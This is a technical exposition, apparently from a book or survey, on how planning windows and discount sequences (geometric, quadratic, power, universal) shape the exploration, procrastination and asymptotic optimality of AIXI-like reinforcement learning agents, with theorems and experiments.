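In the extended tiger problem, one door hides a pot of gold and the other a tiger. The agent starts seated and must stand up before it can open a door. Listening reveals the tiger's location with 85% reliability, but only while the agent is seated. A window of four cycles is just long enough to listen twice, stand up and open a door. Veness and colleagues also tested a simpler planner with the same window, which evaluated each first action by following it with random actions. Its average reward was −0.97 per cycle, about what an agent gets by listening forever, since each listen gives a reward of −1. The agent therefore needs a good search method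 as well as a long enough window.

The largest test was a version of Pac-Man in which the agent saw only its immediate surroundings. With a window of four cycles, it learned to avoid walls, look for food and run from ghosts. It sometimes behaved erratically in long corridors with no food or ghosts in sight. The short window may be part of the reason, since both directions look equally good when nothing of interest is within four steps.

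A short window also discourages exploration. In the earlier example of an untested action with a 10% chance of being good, an agent with eight cycles left does not try it. An agent with a receding horizon of 8 always plans as if it had eight cycles left, so it never tries the action, even if it runs for a million cycles. Veness and colleagues therefore forced their agent to explore. During learning, it chose nearly all its actions at random at first and fewer as time went on.

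AIQI, which Kim and Lee introduced in 2026, has no search window. It predicts the discounted reward that each action will bring over the next H cycles and usually takes the action with the highest prediction, but occasionally picks one at random. It can check a prediction only after H cycles, when all the rewards have arrived, so it always learns from returns that are at least H cycles old.

Kim and Lee derive the planning horizon H from the discount factor γ instead of setting it for each domain. They make H large enough that rewards beyond it carry only a tiny share of the total weight. Their theorem guarantees that the agent eventually comes within 0.1 of the optimal value, on a scale from 0 to 1, if H is at least 66 for γ = 0.9 or at least 917 for γ = 0.99.

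### Terminal values

Control engineers routinely use receding horizons to run chemical plants and steer vehicles, a method called *model predictive control*. They have two main ways to make this method safe.

One option is to add a *terminal value*, an estimate of the value of everything that happens after the window. A plain receding horizon sets this value to 0. Hutter notes that chess programs add a heuristic reward where the search stops, for example for the pieces still on the board. If the terminal value were exactly the value of acting optimally from then on, a window of one cycle would be enough, because the agent would be applying the recursion that defines $V^*$.

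An inexact estimate can still be useful. In a typical control problem, the engineer wants to bring a system to a target state and keep it there, and each cycle away from the target has a cost. Suppose every plan must end at the target, where staying put costs nothing. After one step, the controller can still follow the rest of its old plan and then stay at the target for one more cycle. The cost of doing so is the old plan's cost minus the cost of the step just taken, and the controller switches to a new plan only if that plan's cost is lower still. The total cost therefore never exceeds the cost of the first plan, even though the controller plans again in every cycle. A terminal cost has the same effect if, from any state where a plan may end, some action lowers the terminal cost by at least the cost of that cycle.

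This guarantee depends on there being a penalty for delay. When the reward grows and waiting carries no penalty, even an agent that must plan to collect within its window can keep postponing collection by one more cycle. If waiting carried a penalty of 0.1 per cycle, the agent with h = 2 would wait once, to gain 1/6, and then collect 2/3 in cycle 2, because waiting again would gain only 1/12.

The other way is to make the window long enough that delaying the approach to the target has a higher total cost within the window than starting it now. The controller then needs no terminal value. This works if the controller can reach the target from any state at a total cost of at most some fixed multiple of the current cycle's cost. The engineer has to know that multiple to work out how long the window must be.

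AIXI has no ready-made terminal value to use at the end of its planning window, because it has no target state and its designer doesn't know the environment. Its state is its whole history, which never recurs, so it can't look up what a state was worth last time. The designer also can't specify a safe way to continue in every computable environment, since the agent may already have made a mistake from which it can't recover. For the same reason, no single window is long enough for every computable environment.

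Ideally, the terminal value would be the value of acting optimally after the window, but AIXI's formula is meant to calculate that value, and defining it requires a lifetime or a discount sequence. With a discount sequence, the agent could learn an approximate terminal value from experience, much as AIQI learns to predict its returns. The length of the window would then mainly affect how much the agent has to compute, and the discount would determine how much the future counts.

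## Discounting and the effective horizon

A discount sequence removes the lifetime m from the formula. Its weights have a finite sum, so the discounted total converges without a last cycle.

But the agent still has a horizon. If rewards lie between 0 and 1, everything from h cycles ahead onward adds at most

$$\frac{\Gamma_{k+h}}{\Gamma_k}$$

to the value in cycle k. This share shrinks to zero as h grows, so rewards beyond some distance can affect the agent's choice only when its options are almost tied. The person who picks the weights decides how far away that is.

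### Two ways to measure farsightedness

In his 2006 paper on discounting, Hutter defines the *effective horizon* as the number of cycles after which half the remaining weight is used up:

$$h_k^{\text{eff}} = \min\{\,h \ge 0 : \Gamma_{k+h} \le \tfrac12\,\Gamma_k\,\}$$

*Nonparametric General Reinforcement Learning* (Leike, 2016) replaces the half with any share ε. The ε-effective horizon is the smallest h for which $\Gamma_{k+h}/\Gamma_k \le \varepsilon$, and an agent that ignores everything beyond it misjudges the value of a policy by at most ε. With geometric weights and γ = 0.95, the next 13.5 cycles or so cover half the remaining weight and about 90 cover 99%, regardless of the agent's age.

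Hutter's second measure is the *quasi-horizon*, $\Gamma_k/\gamma_k$, which is the remaining weight divided by the present cycle's weight. For γ = 0.95 it is 20. An agent with a quasi-horizon of 20 values a reward of 0.05 in every cycle from now on as much as a single reward of 1 now.

Most rows of the following table come from Hutter's 2006 paper. Leike lists the subgeometric discount, and Hutter proposed the universal discount in his 2003 article. K(k) is the length in bits of the shortest program that prints the number k, and δ is any positive number.

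| Discount | Weight $\gamma_k$ | Remaining weight $\Gamma_k$ | Effective horizon | Quasi-horizon |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fixed lifetime | 1 up to cycle m, then 0 | $m-k+1$ | $(m-k+1)/2$ | $m-k+1$ |
| Geometric | $\gamma^k$ | $\gamma^k/(1-\gamma)$ | $\ln 2/\ln(1/\gamma)$ | $1/(1-\gamma)$ |
| Subgeometric | $e^{-\sqrt{k}}/\sqrt{k}$ | about $2e^{-\sqrt{k}}$ | about $1.4\sqrt{k}$ | about $2\sqrt{k}$ |
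| Quadratic | $1/(k(k+1))$ | $1/k$ | $k$ | $k+1$ |
| Power | $k^{-1-\delta}$ | about $k^{-\delta}/\delta$ | about $(2^{1/\delta}-1)\,k$ | about $k/\delta$ |
| Near-harmonic | $1/(k\ln^2 k)$ | about $1/\ln k$ | about $k^2$ | about $k\ln k$ |
| Universal | $2^{-K(k)}$ | not computable | grows faster than any computable function | irregular, at most $2^{K(k)}$ |

Two agents can have the same effective horizon and still weight the distant future very differently. In cycle 14, the quadratic agent and the geometric agent with γ = 0.95 both have an effective horizon of 14 cycles, rounding up to whole cycles. But the quadratic agent takes 1,386 cycles to use up 99% of its remaining weight, compared with 90 for the geometric agent.

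The difference grows with age. In Hutter's stream of one 1, two 0s, three 1s, four 0s and so on, a run of 99 ones begins in cycle 4,852. The geometric agent values the stream at 0.99 when that run begins and at 0.01 when the next run of zeros begins, because it hardly looks beyond the current run. The quadratic agent looks thousands of cycles ahead, so it values the stream at about 0.5 both times.

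### The exploration threshold

The quasi-horizon also determines when an agent tries something new. In the earlier example, a familiar action gives a reward of ½ every cycle, while an untested action gives either 1 every cycle, with probability p, or 0 every cycle.

With discount weights, staying with the familiar action is worth $\Gamma_k/2$. Trying the new action is worth

$$p\,\Gamma_k + (1-p)\,\frac{\Gamma_{k+1}}{2}$$

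because the agent returns to the familiar action in the next cycle if the test fails. Substituting $\Gamma_k - \gamma_k$ for $\Gamma_{k+1}$ and dividing by $\gamma_k$ gives the condition for trying, with q as the quasi-horizon:

$$p > \frac{1}{q+1}$$

Under a fixed lifetime, q is the number n of cycles left, which gives the earlier threshold of 1/(n + 1).

For a geometric agent with γ = 0.9, q is 10 at every age, so the agent always refuses options with p below 1/11. If the programs in which the new action is good hold a share $2^{-b}$ of AIXI's remaining weight, this agent refuses the action once b reaches 4. Even an agent with γ = 0.999999 refuses it once b reaches 20.

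A quadratic agent has a threshold of 1/(k + 2), which falls toward zero as k grows. If p = 0.1, then from cycle 9 onward trying the new action is better than never trying it.

However, the agent may do better still by waiting. A failed test loses the reward of one cycle, and under the quadratic discount that cycle weighs 1/2 at the start but only 1/272 in cycle 16. Comparing a test now with a test in the next cycle gives a stricter condition:

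$$p > \frac{\gamma_k - \gamma_{k+1}}{2\gamma_k - \gamma_{k+1}}$$

For the quadratic discount, the right-hand side is 2/(k + 4). If the option stays open, an agent with p = 0.1 waits until cycle 16. At that point it is indifferent between testing immediately and testing one cycle later. With p = $2^{-20}$, it waits for about 2.1 million cycles. The agent eventually tries every such option, however small p is. For the geometric discount, the two conditions coincide, so the agent tries the new action immediately or never.

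### Settling on the worse machine

The geometric agent's failure to explore has a well-known counterpart in *bandit problems*, in which an agent repeatedly chooses between slot machines with unknown payouts. Each reward depends only on the machine just played, so no mistake does lasting damage. But a geometrically discounting agent that learns by Bayes' rule may settle on a worse machine forever.

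Suppose one of two machines always pays ½, and the other pays 1 with a fixed probability and otherwise 0. The agent knows that this probability is either 0.8 or 0.2 and initially considers both equally likely. Each win multiplies the odds in favor of 0.8 by 4, and each loss divides them by 4.

With γ = 0.9, the best policy is to play the unknown machine until losses outnumber wins by two. The odds are then 16 to 1 against the machine being good, and the agent expects to lose more reward by trying it again than it would gain from what it might learn. It then plays the safe machine, which teaches it nothing more about the unknown one, so it has no reason to switch back. The agent abandons a good machine in this way with probability (1/4)² = 1/16.

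| γ | Excess of losses at which the agent gives up | Chance of abandoning a good machine |
|---|---|---|
| 0.9 | 2 | 1 in 16 |
| 0.99 | 3 | 1 in 64 |
| 0.999 | 5 | 1 in 1,024 |

More patience makes the error rarer but never rules it out. Rothschild proved in 1974 that it can happen with two machines that either pay out or don't, and Banks and Sundaram extended this in 1992 to more general payouts. *Incomplete Learning from Endogenous Data in Dynamic Allocation* (Brezzi and Lai, 2000) gave a simple proof that covers both results. The survey *The Finite-Horizon Two-Armed Bandit Problem with Binary Responses* (2019) stresses that the error depends on discounting, since Kelly showed in 1981 that the corresponding rule without discounting learns completely.

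An agent's *regret* is how much less reward it collects than an agent that knew the better machine from the start. If the unknown machine is good, the agent with γ = 0.9 has a 1/16 chance of eventually losing 0.3 per cycle. This averages about 0.019 per cycle, so its expected regret grows in proportion to time. Lattimore and Hutter point out that with other algorithms, regret grows only logarithmically with time. They explain that the geometric agent has no incentive to explore beyond a certain amount, because the benefit of knowing more comes too late.

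Judged by its own weights, the agent is right to give up. Francetich and Kreps (2019), in *Choosing a Good Toolkit, II*, studied a related problem in which a decision maker picks a set of tools in each period and learns only about the tools in that set. They simulated two popular methods that eventually find the best option. For a decision maker who discounts, these methods can do worse than ones that account for the reward lost by exploring. The bandit result is therefore an objection to geometric weights only for someone who gives the long run more weight than they do.

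Francetich and Kreps also show that the loss disappears as γ approaches 1. A decision maker can try all the tools at once in periods 1, 2, 4, 8 and so on, and otherwise use the set that looks best. The tests become rarer but never stop, so the decision maker learns the truth while spending a vanishing share of the time testing. As γ approaches 1, the value of this strategy approaches that of knowing the truth from the start, and the optimal strategy for each γ is at least as good.

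Learning can also stop when the agent chooses from a continuous range of actions. Loertscher and McLennan (2020), in *Some People Never Learn, Rationally*, study a decision maker for whom one action reveals nothing. When her belief is close to the one at which this action looks best, she picks actions that reveal very little. They prove that if the discount factor is small enough, her beliefs can move ever closer to that point without reaching the truth.

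### Geometric discounting and its time scale

The time scale 1/(1 − γ) is as arbitrary as the lifetime m, and no value is long enough for every task. Hutter notes that an effective horizon of 5 is enough for tic-tac-toe but not for chess.

Letting γ approach 1 brings back the problem of infinite lifetimes. In the example of the reward that grows while the agent waits, an agent with γ = 0.999999 waits until around cycle 1,000 to collect. Its value approaches 1 as γ does, but in the limit it never collects anything.

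The designer can't start with a small γ and raise it later. An agent that uses 0.9 in cycle 1 and 0.99 from cycle 2 onward changes the ratios between later weights, so by Lattimore and Hutter's theorem it may abandon its plans. For the agent to become more farsighted with age, the designer has to build that change into the weights from the start, as in the quadratic discount.

On the other hand, a constant horizon is better for learning, because a geometric agent's age eventually becomes much greater than its horizon, as Hutter's argument for trusting ξ requires. The quadratic agent never meets this condition, since its effective horizon always equals its age. The subgeometric discount in Leike's table is a compromise. In cycle 10,000 its effective horizon is about 139, much less than the agent's age, and its exploration threshold of roughly $1/(2\sqrt{k}+1)$ still falls to zero. However,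 the threshold falls slowly. For $p = 2^{-20}$ the agent waits about 270 billion cycles before exploring, compared with 2.1 million for the quadratic agent.

### Power discounting and the agent's age

In 2006 Hutter recommended the quadratic discount because it makes the agent look further ahead as it ages and doesn't introduce an artificial time scale. He compared this with people, who at age k rarely plan more than k years ahead.

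Another advantage of power weights is that the length of a cycle hardly affects how many seconds ahead the agent looks. If an engineer divides each cycle into ten shorter ones, the agent's age in cycles becomes ten times as large, and its effective horizon grows in proportion, so it looks equally far ahead in seconds. A geometric agent with γ = 0.95 would look only a tenth as far ahead unless the engineer also adjusted γ.

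The agent's behavior does depend on when its clock starts. Suppose a quadratic agent can have a reward of 1 now or 1.5 ten cycles later. The later reward is worth more if

$$1.5 \times \frac{k(k+1)}{(k+10)(k+11)} > 1$$

The two sides are equal at k = 44. Before that the agent takes the smaller reward, and afterwards it waits for the larger one. Two agents with the same knowledge and options can therefore act differently only because one clock reads 40 and the other 50. A person's age is counted from birth, but the starting point for a machine is less obvious. If someone copies a trained agent to new hardware, it is unclear whether the copy's clock should continue or start again at 1.

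Starting the cycle count at 1 makes the agent extremely shortsighted at first. The quadratic discount puts half of all the weight on cycle 1, so a new agent prefers a reward of 1 in that cycle to 0.99 in every later cycle. In Hutter's example where the first action leads to heaven or hell, a modest immediate reward would be enough to make this agent choose hell. The designer could start the count at 1,000 instead, which reduces the first cycle's share of the weight to 1/1,001, but would then have to justify the choice of 1,000.

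The ratio of the agent's effective horizon to its age depends on the exponent in the discount weights. With weights $k^{-3}$, the horizon is about 0.4 times the agent's age. With $k^{-2}$ it is about equal to the agent's age, and with $k^{-1.1}$ it is about 1,000 times the agent's age. Hutter requires this ratio to be a small constant, which rules out $k^{-1.1}$ but doesn't single out $k^{-2}$.

In 2003 Hutter thought a horizon proportional to age might serve all practical needs, but he was uncomfortable building such a limit into the theory from the beginning and preferred the universal discount.

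### Universal discounting

The universal discount gives cycle k the weight $2^{-K(k)}$, and these weights add up to at most 1. Numbers with short programs get large weights, and some of these numbers are enormous. If the shortest programs for $10^{100}$ and for some seven-digit number are both 30 bits long, rewards in those two cycles count equally. This makes the effective horizon grow faster than any computable function.

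Hutter calls the universal discount's horizon the largest for which the sum of rewards is guaranteed to be finite and *enumerable*, meaning that a program can approximate the sum ever more closely from below. His main argument is that the universal discount lets a designer imitate all greedier ones. To make the agent act as if it discounted geometrically with γ = 0.9, the designer multiplies the reward in cycle k by $c \times 0.9^k$, for a small constant c. Because the weight $2^{-K(k)}$ is never smaller than some fixed fraction of a computable discount's weight, a suitable c keeps these rewards within the limit that the universal discount sets for each cycle.

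Making a geometric agent act like a quadratic one soon becomes impossible. With γ = 0.95, the designer would have to make rewards in cycle 1,000 about $3.6 \times 10^{16}$ times as large as in cycle 1. The universal discount thus seems to leave the designer the most options.

The argument has a gap because it depends on who applies the discount. If the designer discounts the rewards before giving them out and the agent only adds them up, the imitation works. But then the designer has chosen a time preference and built it into the rewards, as in Legg and Hutter's environments with a bounded total, and the universal weights only limit the rewards. If the agent instead multiplies each reward by $2^{-K(k)}$, the designer must first divide by that weight to cancel it. No program can do this exactly, because K(k) is not computable.

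The imitation also needs ever smaller rewards, but Hutter's definition of AIXI allows only finitely many percepts, so there is a smallest positive reward. The designer could instead give a full reward with a shrinking probability. To imitate γ = 0.9, though, that probability would already be below one in a billion by cycle 200, and the agent would then receive almost no rewards to learn from.

Without such imitation, the agent can prefer a much smaller, later reward just because a shorter program prints the later cycle's number. Suppose it is in cycle 743,912, and the shortest program that prints this number is 27 bits long, while the shortest for 1,000,000 is 15 bits long. A reward in cycle 1,000,000 then counts $2^{12}$ = 4,096 times as much as one now, so the agent would turn down a reward of 1 now for a reward of 0.001 about a quarter of a million cycles later.

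In cycle 1,000,000, the agent's quasi-horizon is at most $2^{15}$, so it refuses any test with p below about 1 in 33,000 and waits for a cycle with less weight. These preferences also depend on the choice of universal computer. Switching to a computer on which the shortest program for a cycle's number is ten bits longer reduces that cycle's weight by a factor of about a thousand.

Several proofs don't cover the universal discount because they assume properties it lacks. Leike assumes throughout his thesis that the discount is computable. Hutter's 2006 theorems, which compare discounted value with long-run average reward, assume that the discount weights never rise from one cycle to the next.

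The near-harmonic discount avoids most of these problems. Hutter describes it as similar to the discount $2^{-K(k)}$, which is at most $1/k$ for most $k$ and at least a constant times $1/(k\log^2 k)$ for all $k$. The near-harmonic weights follow this lower bound and are smooth and computable. In cycle 1,000, however, the agent looks about a million cycles ahead, far beyond its experience, so Hutter's objection to learning with a long horizon applies in full.

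### Experiments with AIXIjs

*Generalised Discount Functions applied to a Monte-Carlo AIμ Implementation* (Lamont, Aslanides and colleagues, 2017) compares discount functions in simulation. The experiments used AIXIjs, a browser program that simulates agents related to AIXI in small environments. *AIXIJS* (Aslanides, 2016) describes the program. The agent was AIμ, which knows its environment, so differences in behavior couldn't come from learning. It planned by sampling possible futures up to a fixed depth.

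In every cycle the agent could take a reward of 4 or choose another action, which gave nothing until it had been chosen six times in a row and then gave 1,000. Over 200 cycles, always taking the small reward earned 792 and always going for the large one earned 33,000.

Besides geometric and power weights, Lamont and colleagues tested *hyperbolic* discounting, which gives a reward d cycles away the weight 1/(1 + κd). Psychologists and economists use it to model human behavior. The agent may change its plans because the weights depend on the delay from its current cycle and aren't geometric.

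| Discount | Setting | Behavior | Total reward |
|---|---|---|---|
| Geometric | γ from 0.1 to 0.4 | always takes 4 | 792 |
| Geometric | γ = 0.5 | switches erratically | not reported |
| Geometric | γ from 0.6 to 1 | always goes for 1,000 | 33,000 |
| Hyperbolic | κ from 1 to 1.6 | always takes 4 | 792 |
| Hyperbolic | κ = 1.8 | always takes 4, always plans to go for 1,000 next | 792 |
| Hyperbolic | κ from 2 to 3 | always goes for 1,000 | 33,000 |
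| Power | weights $k^{-1.01}$ | takes 4 for about 100 cycles, then alternates, then always goes for 1,000 | 15,412 |

Lamont and colleagues conclude that, with suitable search settings, the agents behaved as theory predicts. The hyperbolic agent with κ = 1.8 procrastinated forever, the power agent became more farsighted with age, and neither the geometric nor the power agent departed from the plan it had made in the previous cycle.

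But a direct calculation shows that an exact planner would choose the large reward from the start. Under the power discount, the large reward is worth $1000 \times 6^{-1.01}$, or about 164, in cycle 1, while taking the small reward in all seven cycles that the search covered is worth about 10. With this exponent the effective horizon is already around $10^{30}$ cycles in cycle 1, so the discount alone can't explain the agent's 100 shortsighted cycles. Even with weights $k^{-3}$, an exact planner would take the small reward only once and switch in cycle 2.

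The hyperbolic results don't match exact planning either. With κ = 1.8, starting at once is worth 1000/10 = 100, while taking a reward of 4 first and starting in the next cycle is worth about 89, so an exact planner wouldn't procrastinate. Lattimore and Hutter note that larger values of κ should also make an agent less farsighted, but in the experiment they made it more farsighted. For geometric weights, the switch to the large reward should come at γ of about 0.36, and at 0.5 the large reward is already worth about four times as much as the small ones.

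The likely cause is the sampled search. Lamont and colleagues gave the power agent 100,000 samples, ten times as many as the others, and a much weaker tendency to explore within the search. They explain that the shrinking weights would otherwise have made its behavior erratic. Aslanides had examined how AImu's performance in this kind of environment depends on that exploration setting. So the experiments illustrate procrastination and growing farsightedness, but they are weak evidence about which discount causes them. A better test would use a planner that calculates the values exactly and a large reward of perhaps 30 instead of 1,000.

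### General discounts in deep reinforcement learning

In *Decoupling Time and Risk*, Moghimi, Coache and Ku (2026) train neural networks on tasks that include Atari video games, and show that a designer who leaves geometric weights must also give the policy the time as an input. A geometric agent can ignore elapsed time because the relative weights of the coming rewards are always the same. With other fixed weights, the best action in the same situation may depend on how much time has passed.

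Under weights of 1/(1 + t), where t is counted from the start of the task, one step of delay halves a reward's weight at t = 0 but reduces it by only about a tenth at t = 9. An earlier method by Fedus and colleagues did not include time, and Moghimi and colleagues report better results on the Atari games when they include it.

The choice of discount also changed the best plan in a small grid world, where an agent that maximized only expected reward had to commit to one of six targets. With geometric weights and γ = 0.8, the best target was four moves away and worth 17.9, compared with 16 for a target two moves away. With the weights 1/(1 + t), the nearer of these two targets was better, worth 10 compared with 8.75 for the farther one.

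The main algorithm in *Decoupling Time and Risk* works backward from a known final step, as AImu does with a fixed lifetime. Under many general discounts, the ratio between successive weights approaches 1, so the usual method for endless tasks is not guaranteed to converge. For these tasks, Moghimi and colleagues therefore use the general discount up to a planning horizon and geometric weights afterwards, and they prove a bound on the resulting loss. The designer must choose both the planning horizon and the discount factor γ for the geometric weights.

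## Which theorems about AIXI depend on the horizon

Most guarantees for learning agents concern the long run. A typical guarantee is that, after enough experience, the agent does as well as one that knew its environment from the start. An agent with a fixed lifetime has no long run, because rewards after cycle m don't count, so we can only compare different agents with longer and longer lifetimes. With a discount sequence, we can follow a single agent forever, but which guarantees hold depends on how fast its effective horizon grows.

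### Learning whatever some policy can learn

In 2002, Hutter studied agents that plan with a mixture ξ over a list of environments, which may be much shorter than AIXI's list of all computable ones. He calls a policy *self-optimizing* if its average reward approaches the best possible average in every environment on the list. He proved that if any self-optimizing policy exists for a list, the policy optimal for ξ is self-optimizing.

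For a fixed lifetime m, the proof takes only a few lines. Let a policy's shortfall in an environment be the total reward it loses compared with the best policy there. The mixture policy has the highest weighted average reward, so it also has the lowest weighted average shortfall. If some other policy falls short by at most Δ(m) in every environment, then the mixture policy's weighted average shortfall is at most Δ(m) as well. The true environment μ, with weight $w_\mu$, contributes $w_\mu$ times its own shortfall to this average, and no contribution is negative. Therefore

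$$V^*_\mu - V^{\xi}_\mu \;\le\; \frac{\Delta(m)}{w_\mu}$$

where $V^{\xi}_\mu$ is the mixture policy's value in μ. Suppose μ has a weight of 1/1,000 and the other policy never falls more than 1,000 rewards short. The mixture policy then falls at most a million rewards short. This bound is useless for a lifetime of a million cycles, but over a billion cycles it comes to only 0.001 per cycle.

Each lifetime m defines a different agent, though, so the theorem doesn't describe how a single agent improves with age, a weakness Hutter acknowledges. No theorem could describe this for a fixed m, because the agent's age k never exceeds m.

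Hutter therefore replaced the lifetime with a discount sequence and compared values from cycle k onward as k grows. The bound now contains the current weight of the true environment, which changes with experience. If that weight shrank to zero, the bound would be worthless, but he proved that this has probability zero.

The two versions treat permanent mistakes differently. If the agent's first action leads to hell, where every later reward is 0, its average reward from cycle 1 to m is far below the best possible. But its value from cycle 2 onward is as high as any policy could then achieve, so the discounted version counts the agent as optimal. Lattimore and Hutter (2011), in *Asymptotically Optimal Agents*, acknowledge the same flaw in their own definitions and consider it unavoidable when some mistakes are permanent.

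### Ergodic environments need a growing horizon

Hutter's theorem is useful only for lists that have a self-optimizing policy. His main example is a list of *Markov decision processes*, environments in which the next percept depends only on the last percept and the current action. Such an environment is *ergodic* in his sense if some policy keeps returning to every state, so the agent can recover from any mistake.

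For a lifetime of m cycles, a simple policy does well in all of them. It acts at random for the first $m^{2/3}$ cycles, estimates how the environment responds, and then follows the best policy for its estimate. With m = 1,000,000, the random phase lasts 10,000 cycles, or 1% of the lifetime. Estimation errors shrink with the square root of the number of observations, so they also reduce the average reward by on the order of 1%, up to a factor that depends on the environment. A longer random phase would improve the estimate but lose more reward to random actions, and a shorter one would do the reverse.

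A discounting agent faces the same tradeoff in every cycle k. If it explores for Δ cycles, it uses up a share of its remaining weight equal to

$$1 - \frac{\Gamma_{k+\Delta}}{\Gamma_k}$$

Under the quadratic discount, exploring for Δ cycles from cycle k uses up a fraction Δ/(k + Δ) of the remaining discount weight. For 100 cycles of exploration, that is 9% starting at cycle 1,000 but only 0.1% starting at cycle 100,000. Under a geometric discount with γ = 0.95, the same exploration uses up 99.4% whenever it starts. Hutter therefore requires $\gamma_{k+1}/\gamma_k$ to approach 1, which makes the effective horizon grow without bound. The quadratic discount meets this condition, but geometric discounts don't.

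Hutter's definition covers every possible past sequence of actions, including those from which the agent learned nothing, so we can't assume that a geometrically discounting agent explored early in life and can use what it learned. The exploring policy in his proof ignores its history and starts learning afresh in cycle k. The definition alone does not explain the failure, since a Bayesian agent with geometric discounting can settle on the worse of two slot machines forever.

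With a growing horizon, the mixture agent is self-optimizing for any countable list of ergodic Markov decision processes. The proof uses a different exploring policy for each k, and these policies need not form a single plan. Their existence is enough to guarantee that the mixture agent, which is a single time-consistent agent, is self-optimizing.

### Learning in every computable environment

AIXI's list of environments contains every computable one, and no policy is self-optimizing for all of them. Hutter conjectured that AIXI would at least be optimal on average in the long run, but Laurent Orseau refuted this in 2010 and 2013. Lattimore and Hutter summarize his proof as showing that AIXI, like any Bayesian agent with a fixed prior, eventually stops exploring in some environments. *Asymptotic non-learnability of universal agents with computable horizon functions*, Orseau's 2013 paper,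 presents this behavior as suboptimal in one sense but still the most rational. Under AIXI's own beliefs and discount weights, further tests would not increase its expected reward.

Lattimore and Hutter asked whether any other agent could do better. They measure an agent's shortfall in each cycle as the optimal discounted value minus the agent's own, given the history it has reached. An agent is *strongly asymptotically optimal* if this shortfall goes to zero in every computable environment. It is *weakly asymptotically optimal* if the average shortfall over all cycles so far goes to zero, which lets the agent explore forever if it does so more and more rarely. Both definitions require less than self-optimization, because they consider only histories the agent itself produces.

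No deterministic agent is strongly asymptotically optimal under any computable discount. Suppose γ = 0.9 and the environment always gives reward ½ for "up" and 0 for "down". Three consecutive cycles carry 27% of the remaining discount weight, so playing down in all three lowers the agent's value by about 0.14. A strongly asymptotically optimal agent must therefore stop doing this after some cycle T.

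A second environment is the same except that, after cycle T, the third "down" in a row and every later "down" give a reward of 1. The agent never discovers this, so its value stays at ½ or less, while switching to "down" permanently would be worth 0.81.

For other discounts, the number of consecutive "downs" scales with the agent's effective horizon. The second environment has to calculate that number, so the environment is computable only if the horizon is. The proof therefore needs a computable discount, and the theorem doesn't cover Hutter's universal discount, which isn't computable.

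Weak asymptotic optimality depends on how quickly the horizon grows. Lattimore and Hutter construct an agent that achieves it under geometric discounting in every deterministic computable environment. The agent keeps a list of these environments and normally follows the best policy for the first one that fits its history. In cycle k, with probability 1/k, it starts a burst of random actions lasting log k cycles. With natural logarithms, these bursts take up about 100 of its first million cycles.

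The bursts have to outlast the effective horizon, or the agent might never reach a reward that would change its behavior. Under geometric discounting the horizon is constant, so the growing bursts eventually outlast it. Each long enough burst then has the same small chance of producing the right sequence of actions, and with infinitely many bursts one of them succeeds. This may take a very long time. With γ = 0.9, all but 2.5% of the weight falls within 36 cycles, and the bursts don't reach that length until about cycle $4 \times 10^{15}$.

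Under the quadratic discount, no agent is even weakly asymptotically optimal. An agent's effective horizon equals its age, so an agent that starts exploring in cycle 1,000 has to continue until cycle 2,000 to cover a whole horizon. Suppose "up" gives a reward of ½ and "down" gives ¼. Every time the agent plays "down" from some cycle t to cycle 2t, its average shortfall over the first 2t cycles is at least 1/64. If it keeps doing this, the average does not converge to zero. If it stops, there is another environment where "down" gives a reward of 1, but only after such a stretch. The agent then gets at most ½ there, while a policy that always plays "down" is worth at least 5/8.

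Lattimore and Hutter expect the impossibility result to extend to any computable discount whose horizon grows in proportion to the agent's age $k$, and the positive result to extend to horizons that grow no faster than $\log k$. The subgeometric discount has a horizon of roughly $1.4\sqrt{k}$, which lies between these two cases.

A growing horizon helps in ergodic Markov decision processes but can make even weak optimality impossible across all computable environments. In an ergodic environment, the time needed to learn is fixed, so an agent with a growing horizon eventually looks far enough ahead for learning to be worthwhile. Among all computable environments, there is always one whose reward lies just beyond what the agent explores. An agent with geometric discounting has an easier standard to meet, because the optimal policy it is compared with is equally shortsighted.

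Lattimore and Hutter's result that no computable policy is weakly asymptotically optimal doesn't depend on the horizon. It holds under any discount because a computable environment can run the same program as the agent and give a reward of 1 only when the agent's action differs from the program's output.

### Long-run average and far-future value

In 2006, Hutter compared two ways of judging an endless stream of rewards: the average reward from cycle 1 to cycle m as m goes to infinity, and the discounted value from cycle k onward as k goes to infinity. He proved that if both limits exist, they are equal for any bounded rewards and any discount whose weights never rise. But either limit can exist without the other, depending on how the quasi-horizon $\Gamma_k/\gamma_k$ grows compared with the agent's age k.

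| Growth of the quasi-horizon | Example | If the average has a limit | If the discounted value has a limit |
|---|---|---|---|
| Slower than age | Geometric | The value may have none | The average has the same limit |
| In proportion to age | Power | The value has the same limit | The average has the same limit |
| Faster than age | Near-harmonic | The value has the same limit | The average may have none |

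A reward stream that alternates between 1 and 0 has a long-run average of ½. Under a geometric discount with γ = 0.9, its value alternates forever between 0.526 and 0.474, because the current reward carries the most weight.

The opposite case is the stream of one 1, two 0s, four 1s and so on, whose average oscillates between one third and two thirds. Under the quadratic discount, its value oscillates between the same two limits, because each run holds half the remaining weight when it starts. Under the near-harmonic discount, a run that starts in cycle $2^j$ holds only about 1/(j + 1) of the remaining weight, so the value averages over more and more runs and settles at ½.

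To prove that the average determines the value, Hutter writes the discounted value as a weighted combination of averages that all start in cycle 1, and subtracts the part before cycle k. If those averages are within ε of their limit, the discounted value is within

$$\left(1 + \frac{2k}{\Gamma_k/\gamma_k}\right)\varepsilon$$

of the same limit. For the quadratic discount the factor in front of ε stays below 3. For a geometric discount with γ = 0.95 it is 101 in cycle 1,000 and 10,001 in cycle 100,000, so the bound becomes useless. A better proof wouldn't help. For every discount whose quasi-horizon fails to keep pace with age, Hutter constructs a stream that has a long-run average but no limiting value. He does the same in the other direction for quasi-horizons that outgrow every multiple of the agent's age.

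Power discounts are therefore the only type in the table where each limit implies the other, which is one of Hutter's reasons for recommending the quadratic discount. The theorem is less helpful for choosing actions, because no finite number of early cycles affects either limit.

### Bad priors

The results so far hold for any mixture that gives every environment on the list a positive weight. The weights depend on which universal computer runs the programs. In *Bad Universal Priors and Notions of Optimality*, Leike and Hutter show that this choice can determine everything the agent does, though Hutter had expected it to matter little. One of their two constructions works only for a finite lifetime.

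Under the first, the *indifference prior*, every policy is optimal. Suppose there are two actions, 0 and 1. Leike and Hutter modify an ordinary universal computer so that every program must begin with a key of m bits. In each of the first m cycles, the modified computer reads the next bit of the key. It passes the agent's action on unchanged if the bit is 0 and swaps it for the other action if the bit is 1. It then runs the rest of the program as the original computer would.

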